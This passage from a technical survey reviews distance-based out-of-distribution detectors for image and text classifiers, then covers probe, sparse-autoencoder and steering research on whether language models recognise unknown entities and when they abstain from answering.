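of its logit $v_i$. Whatever the known classes lose goes to the unknown class, whose logit is $\hat v_0 = \sum_i v_i(1-\omega_i)$. OpenMax then applies softmax to all the classes, including the new one. It rejects the image if "unknown" wins, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

Softmax gave "dog" a probability of 0.997 for the picture with logits of 8 for "dog", 2 for "frog" and 1 for "bird". Let $\alpha = 3$, and suppose the picture's activation vector is far from the means for dogs and frogs, so that $F = 0.9$ for both. The logit for "dog" is multiplied by 0.4 and falls to 3.2, the logit for "frog" is multiplied by 0.7 and falls to 1.4, and the logit for "bird" stays at 1. The unknown class gets the amounts removed, 4.8 + 0.6 = 5.4, as its logit. Its probability is then 0.88, and that of "dog" is 0.10. If the activation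 vector had been close to both means, the unknown class would have had a logit of 0 and "dog" a probability of 0.996.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained on the thousand ImageNet categories. They used 50,000 images from those categories, 15,000 from 360 other categories, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look like noise or abstract patterns to people but which networks classify with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of about 4 percentage points. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also too many known ones.

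Bendale and Boult also proved that a threshold on the unknown probability limits open space risk, the danger of labelling regions far from known examples. But the proof relies on distance between activation vectors, so it doesn't cover cases where the network maps an unknown object to the same place as a known one. They report that this happens with close variants of known classes. For example, an unfamiliar kind of shark activates much the same logits as a familiar one, so OpenMax will probably accept it.

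### The Mahalanobis score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance one step earlier, using the feature vector $z$ from which the network computes its logits. They averaged the feature vectors of each class to get a mean $\mu_k$, and computed one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much features vary around their class means. The squared Mahalanobis distance to class $k$ is

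$$D_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

and the detection score is the smallest of these distances, $\min_k D_k(z)$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts all directions on a common scale. A deviation of 2 counts for little in a direction where known examples typically vary by 5, and for a lot where they vary by 0.1.

The method has a close connection to softmax. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $k$ is then proportional to $\pi_k e^{-D_k(z)/2}$, where $\pi_k$ is how common the class is. Expanding the distance gives

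$$D_k(z) = z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - 2\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. The remaining terms are linear in $z$, like the logits in a classifier's last layer. Softmax therefore discards the term that grows as an input moves away from all the data, while the Mahalanobis score keeps it.

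An example with two classes in two dimensions shows the difference. Class A has its mean at (0, 0) and class B at (4, 0). The classes are equally common and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so the Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance. The last column is for a variant explained below.

| Point | Probability of the likelier class | Squared distance to nearest mean | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
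| (0, 0), the centre of A | 0.9997 | 0 | −0.8 |
| (2, 0), midway between A and B | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| (−6, 0) | almost 1 | 36 | 23.2 |
| (0, 6) | 0.9997 | 36 | −0.8 |

The point (−6, 0) has a squared distance of 36 from A and 100 from B. The probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-(100-36)/2}) = 1/(1+e^{-32})$, which is about $10^{-14}$ less than 1. The classifier is more confident here than at the centre of class A, although only about one in 66 million members of A would lie this far out. A threshold that accepts 95 percent of known points is at a squared distance of about 6, so the Mahalanobis score easily rejects (−6, 0) and accepts the midpoint, which is close enough to both classes. A confidence threshold would accept (−6, 0) and reject the midpoint.

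Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as unknowns. The AUROC was 0.899 for softmax confidence and 0.939 for the Mahalanobis score. Two additions raised it to 0.991: a small change to each image that reduces its distance to the nearest class, and a weighted sum of distances from several layers. Both additions have settings to tune, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, criticize Lee's team and several others for choosing such settings using test samples, including unknown ones. Lee and colleagues had already reported that tuning on known data alone works nearly as well.

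### The relative Mahalanobis score

The distance adds up deviations in every direction, including directions unrelated to the difference between known and unknown. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, studied a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the unknowns. They split the distance into contributions from each direction in which the features vary. The unknown images were farther out than the known images in the 120 directions with the most variation, and about as far out in the others. Those other directions made up a large part of the total distance, which hid the difference.

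Their remedy subtracts the distance to a single "background" Gaussian, which they fit to all the training data without regard to class:

$$\text{score}(z) = \min_k D_k(z) - D_0(z), \qquad D_0(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

In a direction where the classes do not differ, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly the same, so the two distances cancel. In the experiment above, this raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811.

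The relative score misses unknown inputs that differ from known ones only in a direction that doesn't separate the known classes, as the two-class example shows. The background Gaussian has its mean at (2, 0), with a variance of 5 horizontally, because the class centres are spread out in that direction, and 1 vertically. For (−6, 0), the background distance is 64/5 = 12.8, and the relative score of 36 − 12.8 = 23.2 is still high. For (0, 6), the background distance is 36.8, and the relative score is −0.8, the same as at the centre of class A. Vertical distance doesn't affect the relative score because the two classes don't differ vertically.

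Ren and colleagues also found that the correction can become unnecessary. With a large image model they had fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the plain score reached 0.944 and the relative score 0.931. They suggest that fine-tuning had removed most of the uninformative directions. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) later tried to fix the covariance matrix instead, and also reports that the plain distance performs poorly on closely related unknowns.

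### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of a trained network, and it rejected that assumption. Their method makes no assumption about shape. It divides every feature vector by its length, stores the resulting vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ for the whole training set, and scores a new input $z^*$ by its distance to the $k$-th closest of them:

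$$r_k(z^*) = \lVert z^* - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Setting the threshold to accept 95 percent of known images requires no examples of unknowns, although the team did use a validation procedure to choose $k$, which was 50 for CIFAR-10.

With that threshold, the nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted an average of 29 percent of unknowns across five sets of images, compared with 38 percent for the Mahalanobis score and 58 percent for softmax confidence. The rates varied widely between sets. The Mahalanobis score accepted fewer of the house numbers than the nearest-neighbour score did (9 percent against 28 percent) but more of the photographs of places (84 percent against 48 percent).

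Sun and colleagues found that the method worked poorly unless each feature vector was divided by its length. This is a little surprising, because Vaze and colleagues found that unknown images tend to have shorter feature vectors, and the division removes that information. The vector's direction must also carry a good deal of information.

### Distant and closely related unknowns

A network trained on animals and vehicles can easily detect that house numbers are unfamiliar, so *OpenOOD* (2022), a shared set of benchmarks and code, separates "near" unknowns from "far" ones. Near unknowns differ from the known images only in what they show, while far ones also come from a visibly different domain. For CIFAR-10, the near unknowns are other kinds of objects, and the far ones are digits, textures and scenes. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to larger datasets and about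 40 methods. The results below are AUROCs in percent.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| OpenMax | 87.6 | 89.6 | 74.8 | 89.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

On ImageNet, OpenMax and nearest neighbours beat softmax confidence by four to five points for far unknowns but do worse than it for near ones. The plain Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance for near unknowns. The version that combines layers, which did so well on house numbers, scores only 60.4 on near unknowns for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case. The gap between near and far on ImageNet is partly a result of how they sorted those datasets, which was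 by how difficult they were for detectors.

*OpenHAIV* (2025) describes OpenOOD-VLM, an extension of OpenOOD for models that connect images with text. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) still reports its results on OpenOOD's near and far sets.

In September 2026, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues published a harder test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. It consists of 655 images that ImageNet's creators filed under one of its thousand categories but that belong to none of them, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 scores on eight classifiers. Some variant of the Mahalanobis score, fitted to feature vectors scaled to equal length, was best for six of the eight, much better than its position in the table above. But even the best combination of score and classifier wrongly accepted 64 percent of the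 unknowns at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of known images. For one strong classifier, the best score accepted 1 percent of unknown plants, 17 percent of a widely used set of near unknowns, and 65 percent of these images.

### The Familiarity Hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), Thomas Dietterich and Alexander Guyer of Oregon State University proposed an explanation for why distance often does worse than the plain maximum logit. Their hypothesis is that a classifier detects a new kind of object mainly by the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network trained on dogs and birds, for example, has learned detectors for fur, snouts and feathers. A bottle activates few of them, so every logit is low. The network has no detector for glass necks, so nothing in the feature vector identifies the object as a bottle.

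Dietterich and Guyer counted strongly active features in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those classes had on average about ten features above a chosen activation level, while images from the other four classes had about six. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each image to see which features depended on it. Across 857 images of new kinds of objects, nearly all the variation in the maximum logit came from features that respond to the object and normally raise the logit of the predicted class.

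They also tested three predictions.

- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis score, which gives weight to features irrelevant to the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.597, and on ImageNet with closely related unknowns they were 0.732 and 0.515.
- Hiding a known object should make it look new. Blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- Training on additional classes should help, because the network learns more features. Adding 80 classes to a network with 10 known ones raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.757 to 0.886. The Mahalanobis score on the same network reached only 0.588.

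The last two results support the hypothesis fairly well. The first is weaker evidence now, because Rozumnyi and colleagues found that Mahalanobis scores on length-normalized features usually beat the maximum logit. The earlier failures may have come as much from how researchers prepared the features as from a lack of information in them.

Dietterich and Guyer point out that a picture containing both a familiar and a new object will look familiar, because the familiar object activates its usual features. Questions to a language model can have the same problem. In "Did Wilson Brown ever play against LeBron James?", Wilson Brown is invented, but a score for the whole question may not reflect that because the model has learned a great deal about LeBron James.

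### Do distance scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that distance scores have a flaw similar to the one they identify in confidence scores. Distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, while the user wants to know whether the input comes from outside the known classes. An input from a known class can have unusual features, and one from outside those classes can have typical features.

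An unknown input can have nearly the same features as the training data, which makes it hard to detect by distance. Li and colleagues trained a network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95 percent accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

In the other case, the features do contain the difference, but the score obscures it. Li and colleagues used examples of the unknowns to choose the most informative directions in the features of ImageNet classifiers. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the unknowns will be.

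They add that describing the known data more accurately does not always make unknown inputs easier to detect. Suppose known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known data ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and gets an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking inputs by their value gets 0.92, even though it treats −3 as very "known".

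The critique shows that no such score can be reliable in general, but this example also suggests that distance can still be useful. If the unknown inputs were centred on −2 instead, ranking by plain value would give an AUROC of 0.08, while distance from 0 would still give 0.86. Distance is rarely the best score for any particular kind of unknown, but it is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which kind to expect.

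A second reply is that larger models learn more features, so fewer unknowns will look like known inputs. Li and colleagues accept that scale helps but find the improvement slow. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images to estimate the best that any feature-based score could do. Even with features from a very large model, the classifier's AUROC fell more than five points short of perfect on a set of closely related unknowns. They call this error irreducible, which seems too strong, since a linear classifier on the last layer may miss differences that a nonlinear one, or one on an earlier layer, would find.

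Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight models that match images with text, comparing each image with the names of the known classes and a list of names for other things. The models wrongly accepted 59 percent of the unknown images on average with the best automatically generated list, but 14 percent with the correct names of the unknown classes. This is evidence that the features in these models mostly did contain the difference between known and unknown classes, and that the detector lacked information about which differences in the features to use.

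Li and colleagues also reject combining distance with logits, because both come from the same features. They reject measuring how much several trained models disagree, because disagreement shrinks as the known training data grows, even though new classes are just as possible as before.

### Distance scores for text

The method extends easily from images to text classifiers. Ren and colleagues tested it on requests to a virtual assistant, where the known classes are the kinds of request the assistant supports and the unknowns are requests it doesn't. With features from BERT, a language model built to represent text rather than write it, the plain Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.755 and the relative score 0.920. After fine-tuning BERT on the known requests, the two scores reached 0.979 and 0.976, but softmax confidence reached 0.970, so distance was most useful when the model hadn't been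 trained for the task.

A model that writes text has no classes to compute means for, so Ren, Luo and colleagues adapted the relative score to summarization and translation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2023). They averaged the hidden states of each input text into one vector, fitted one Gaussian to the model's training texts and another to a broad collection of general text, and scored each input by the difference between its distances to the two Gaussians. They computed a similar score for the output. These scores detected unfamiliar kinds of text better than the model's token probabilities did, and combining them with those probabilities improved the choice of which outputs to withhold.

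The summarization model was trained on BBC news articles, and the unfamiliar inputs included other outlets' news, forum posts and chat conversations. These differ from the training data in subject, format and tone. The experiment shows that distance can be used to detect a forum post, which is useful for a specialized summarizer, but it gives little evidence about whether distance can be used to detect a person the model has never learned about.

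Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, came closer to that problem. They note that density-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis score, had worked well for text classifiers but not for large models that generate text. Their method computes a Mahalanobis distance for each token at several layers, then trains a linear regression to predict answer quality from these distances. It did better than existing uncertainty scores at choosing which answers to withhold and at checking individual claims. But the regression learns from examples of good and bad answers, so the result doesn't show that distance alone indicates missing knowledge.

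Nearest-neighbour search is also hard to apply in practice. Developers rarely publish the trillions of tokens a large language model learns from, so outside researchers would have to compare inputs with a much smaller reference sample. A sample of 10,000 questions about people would leave out most of the people the model knows. If a tennis player the model knows is missing from the sample, the score can distinguish that player from an invented one only if the model's hidden states already encode the difference.

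### Topic, style or missing knowledge

A question about an invented footballer, such as "Which club did Daniel Harper play for in 2009?", is worded like ordinary text. In the terms of *OpenOOD*, he is a near unknown, the kind that distance scores detect least well. A question in Shakespearean English about a famous footballer could easily be farther from the training data.

A rough calculation shows that Mahalanobis distance could hide even a strong signal that a name is unknown. Suppose a hidden state has 4,000 independent directions, all measured in standard deviations. Of these, 3,999 reflect topic, wording and sentence length, and the last reflects whether the model knows the person. An unknown name shifts the last direction by 5 standard deviations, so that direction alone would separate known from unknown names almost perfectly. But the shift adds only about 25 to a squared Mahalanobis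 distance of around 4,000, which varies by about 89 from one question to the next for unrelated reasons. The AUROC would be about 0.58. Averaging hidden states over the whole question would weaken the signal further, because most of the tokens are not part of the name.

Real hidden states are not this tidy, so the figure is only an illustration. The relative score could in principle remove much of the noise, but only with a suitable background. Subtracting the distance to general text won't help with the footballer, because questions about footballers are common in general text too.

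Researchers could test the objection by putting known and invented names into the same sentence, such as "Which club did ___ play for?", matching the names for length and commonness, and measuring the hidden state at the last token of each name. If distance still separated the two groups, topic and wording could not explain the difference. Researchers should also move known names into unusual sentences. If that raised the score more than replacing a known name with an invented one did, the detector would mostly be measuring style. The published results on summarization and on virtual assistants do not include these controls, so they do not answer the objection.

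The obvious improvement is to fit one Gaussian to hidden states for known names and another to those for unknown names, then compare a new hidden state's distance to each. If both Gaussians have the same covariance matrix, the term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ cancels, as it did for softmax, and the score becomes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. This is a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from hidden states. It can give most of its weight to the one informative direction, but it needs labelled examples of names the model doesn't know.

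## Reading whether the model recognizes a name

Output confidence and distance are indirect signs that a model lacks knowledge. A probe can look for missing knowledge more directly if researchers train it on examples of what the model does and does not know, which they can collect by asking the model questions and checking its answers. Once trained, the probe needs only the question, so it can give a score before the model starts its reply.

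### Predicting "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried an early version of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They asked a model each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. They then trained an extra output at the question's last token to predict the label. Unlike training a probe, this also adjusted the rest of the model. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions separated the questions it usually got right from the others with an AUROC of 0.864.

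The prediction also depended on text in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" it rose from 18 percent to 78 percent when the prompt began with a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. Without further training, the prediction transferred unevenly to other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on completing stories and 0.62 on mathematical word problems.

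Such a score might only measure how hard a question is for any model. Different models lack largely the same facts, so a model could predict fairly well from a general sense of what is obscure. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using only questions that one answered correctly and the other did not. Model A's average prediction was 0.463 for the questions only A could answer and 0.408 for those only B could answer. Model B's averages were 0.477 for its own questions and 0.409 for A's. The predictions therefore contain some information about the particular model, but a difference of about six points is small.

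*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) trained a probe to predict, from an entity's name alone, what share of questions about the entity a model would answer correctly. The model's input was the text "This document describes", followed by the name of a person, place or work. The probe used the average of the hidden states at the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. The data covered 3,472 entities, with about five questions each.

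Across six models, the probe's predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. Views of the entity's Wikipedia page, a common measure of fame, correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. This is better evidence than the comparison of models A and B that a probe can detect more than general obscurity. The scores also fell as models hedged on a larger share of questions.

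In another experiment, Gottesman and Geva trained a model further on paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities. Accuracy on questions about those entities rose by 0.16 on average, and the probe's score rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, but the probe's scores for them hardly changed. Those scores still reflected facts the model stored but had become worse at producing. When the researchers copied the hidden states for the names of these other entities from a middle layer to a late one, skipping the layers between, most of the lost accuracy came back.

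### Known and unknown names in Gemma

A probe finds whatever combination of numbers best fits its labels, and that combination can be hard to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into parts without any labels, and then looked for parts that respond to known or unknown names. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $a(x)$, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

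$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimizes the error of the rebuilt hidden state plus a penalty on the number of nonzero entries:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

Each entry of $a(x)$ is called a latent and has its own direction $d_j$, a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The penalty makes the autoencoder represent each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, many of which have a recognizable meaning.

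Ferrando and colleagues ran the names they had labelled known or unknown, according to how many attributes the model got right, through Gemma 2 and recorded which latents were active at each name's last token. A latent's separation score for unknown names is the share of unknown names on which it is active minus the share of known names on which it is active:

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

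The score for known names subtracts in the opposite order. Suppose a latent is active on 80 percent of unknown basketball players and 10 percent of known ones, so its score for players is 0.7. If its scores for films, cities and songs are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, Ferrando and colleagues would rank it by the lowest, 0.4. A latent that distinguishes known from unknown names only among players therefore ranks low. They also discarded latents that were active on more than 2 percent of random tokens.

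The best latents worked for all four types of entity. They appeared in the middle layers, with scores rising until about layer 9 of the 26 in the smaller Gemma model. The top unknown-entity latent was active on Wilson Brown, the invented player, and on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". It was also active on "Michael Joordan", which is less useful because a user who types that probably means the famous player and should get an answer. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) later measured how well the top latents separate known from unknown names on 800 entities that had not been used to choose the latents. The AUROC was 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent.

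Because the labels came from the model's own answers, Ferrando and colleagues added a check that did not depend on them. They used the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-entity latents were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity latents less often. They acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in the training text, but that would make the difference smaller.

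### Steering and attention

A latent can be active on unknown names without affecting the answer. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs. Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of a latent's direction, $x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. They used the chat version of Gemma 2, whose training, unlike the base version's, encourages it to abstain.

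On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering the smaller model with the unknown-entity latent made it abstain almost every time. The same steering also made it abstain on a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced abstention slightly, and made the model hallucinate an answer about Wilson Brown instead of abstaining. Ferrando and colleagues also changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction, which sharply reduced abstention. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

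The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the latents existed before chat training. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused a signal the model already had.

They also found that the attention heads that extract attributes from a name attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even for known names, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. The signal may therefore affect how much the model retrieves about a name, as well as whether it abstains.

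Steering had a smaller effect on what the model reports about itself, only slightly shifting its answers when it was asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. A separate latent, measured at the end of the question instead of at the name, distinguished questions the model went on to answer correctly from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this latent is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation".

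### A default of not answering

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million features, which play much the same role as latents. For a single prompt, they could then trace which features increased or reduced the activity of others as the model produced its answer.

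In the example, Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". But when a user in a chat asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and said that it could find no definitive record of him. The account below comes from tracing the start of the apology.

1. Features that are active in any chat activate a group of "can't answer" features. Abstention is therefore the default.
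2. The tokens of the name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

Haiku has no features for Batkin that could start the third step, so the default stays in place. Dietterich and Guyer similarly proposed that image classifiers detect a new kind of object mainly by the absence of familiar features. On this account, Haiku doesn't need to have learned features that mark a person as unknown. But a familiar name can switch off the default by mistake when Haiku doesn't know the requested fact, as when it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write.

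Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by changing the features' activity. Raising the "known answer" features for Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Lowering them for Jordan sometimes made it respond with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Most of the other tests also went as predicted, but raising the "unknown name" features for Jordan did not make Haiku abstain. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. They take this to mean that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also describe their examples as successes, since the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

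### Does the model normally use the signal?

The large changes are also a problem for Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, where the steering vector was about twice as long as the hidden state it was added to. Adding a vector that large can change the answer through parts of the model that the latent never affects in normal use.

Che and Li repeated the steering experiment and got a similar result. On 400 questions about unknown entities, abstention rose from 33 to 79 percent. They then set the unknown-entity latent only at the name's last token. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting it far outside that range raised abstention by 12 points.

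They also paired 148 questions about unknown entities with similar questions about known ones. Gemma abstained on 41 more of the unknown questions than of the known ones. If the unknown-entity latent caused this difference, copying its value from each unknown question into the matching known one should make Gemma abstain about as often on both. This closed only 12 percent of the gap, and copying the known-entity latent closed 5 percent. Copying in the other direction, which should reduce abstention on unknown questions, closed 7 percent of the gap for the unknown-entity latent and 20 percent for the known-entity latent. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

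The information does seem to be in the hidden state, but not in a single latent. A question can call a video game "Battlefield Play4Free" or use the rarer name "BFP4F", and Gemma's accuracy was 11 points higher with common names. Copying the entire hidden state at the name's last token from the question with the common name to the one with the rare name recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but copying only the known-entity latent recovered none.

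Che and Li also tried a simpler direction, the average hidden state for unknown names minus the average for known ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the unknown value along this direction into known questions reproduced 89 percent of the gap, but copying the known value into unknown questions removed only 7 percent. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, with 27 percent reproduced and 61 percent removed. One explanation for Llama's result is that the model carries the same information in several places, so changing one of them makes little difference.

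This may also explain why Ferrando and colleagues saw abstention fall sharply when they removed the unknown-entity direction from the weights, which removes it at every layer and token. Che and Li found that setting another direction, which controls whether the model declines instructions, to zero at one token lowered the refusal rate by 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered the rate by 45. Their results show that a single latent at a single token explains little of the model's normal behaviour, but they do not rule out that the model uses a more widely spread version of the signal.

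*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap between detection and behaviour. A probe on Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones, but steering along the difference between the two groups' averages made the model hallucinate more. A direction that detected invented entities was at about 83 degrees, nearly a right angle, to one that made the model abstain.

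The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because many of the invented names, such as the country of Norlandia, look invented. The length of the name's vector before the first layer was enough to classify 83 percent of the questions correctly. The questions also differed in subject and wording, so the difference between the averages may have reflected much besides familiarity. Galeone and colleagues themselves suggest that it captured the structure of the prompts.

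### Familiarity in 1,440 Polish names

Brzezinka controlled for wording by putting every name into the same short Polish question, "Who is ___?" for people and "What is ___?" for cities. The full set has 1,200 real and 240 invented names, divided equally among athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The real names cover ten levels of popularity, measured by views of their Polish Wikipedia pages. Brzezinka chose invented names with about as many tokens as the real ones and checked that no one known by those names turned up in a search.

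He tested twelve models from four families. The Bielik models were built for Polish, and the PLLuM models are existing models trained further on Polish text. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-4 are general multilingual models. For each model, he trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The probe's score measures familiarity, which is how strongly the hidden states indicate that the model encountered an entity in training.

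The table gives AUROCs for telling invented names from real ones, using the largest model of each family and 320 names that were not in the probe's training data.

| Score | Bielik-11B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity probe | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Dispersion | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| MIND | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| EigenTrack | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
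| D²HScore | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Dispersion measures whether a few neurons or many account for most of a layer's activity, and it uses labels only to choose the layer and the formula. The last three rows show published detectors that examine hidden states after the model has written its answer. Brzezinka had to rebuild them with some changes, so the originals might do better. Their designers also meant them to find wrong answers, which is a different task. When he used the scores to predict which real entities a model would mostly describe wrongly, the probe's advantage largely disappeared. The probe reached 0.76 for Bielik and 0.72 for PLLuM, slightly below semantic entropy, which scores how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

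A classifier given only the spelling of the names reached an AUROC of 0.79. The probes did better, but Qwen3's did so by only 0.07. Since Qwen3 knew almost none of the real entities, its probe may have detected that the model had seen a name without learning any facts about the entity, or relied on finer patterns of spelling. Either way, a high AUROC on this test does not show that a probe measures usable knowledge.

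The link between familiarity and popularity is better evidence for Bielik. Brzezinka ranked the real names by familiarity and by page views, then measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is the same order. The average was 0.57 for Bielik-11B and 0.28 for PLLuM-12B, but about 0.1 for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models. The model PLLuM-12B was built from scored 0.10, so the extra Polish text seems to have produced most of the link. Size alone did not produce it, since Qwen3 stayed near 0.1 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Bielik also answered more accurately about popular entities, with 6 percent correct for the least popular tenth and 68 percent for the most popular tenth.

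### Familiarity without abstention

Brzezinka ran a steering experiment on Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four largest models that ever abstained. He took 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones, and computed a familiarity direction $d$ of length one by subtracting the average hidden state of the last two groups from that of the first. While the model wrote, he changed the hidden state $h$ at one layer:

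$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\sqrt{3840}}\, d$$

where 3,840 is the number of entries in $h$. With $\alpha = -24$, the added vector is about 39 percent as long as the hidden state, and abstention on famous athletes rose from 24 to 100 percent. With $\alpha = 8$, or about 13 percent, abstention on obscure and invented athletes fell from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who do not exist. Random vectors of the same length never made it abstain and often turned the text into nonsense.

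These vectors are much shorter than the ones Ferrando and colleagues used, though Brzezinka added them at every token, including those of the answer. He also tested the direction on the same athletes he had used to compute it. He points out that the experiment shows the direction can control abstention, but doesn't show that the model's own familiarity signal normally does.

Even in Gemma-4, something besides familiarity affects abstention. The model abstained in 52 to 64 percent of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in 3 percent of those about cities. Brzezinka interprets the difference as caution specific to biographies.

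The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models never abstained in 1,600 answers each, 400 of them about invented entities. Brzezinka's earlier *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found similar behavior in four sizes of Bielik, which abstained only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes. Yet probes separated famous from invented names almost perfectly even in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters. That model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the number rose with model size to 19.

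Haiku's default of not answering is therefore far from universal. These models encode the difference between famous and invented names but do not act on it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) also studies this gap. A probe is useful in practice because software outside the model can act on the probe's score instead, for example by searching the web before the model answers.

### Invented entities in the answer

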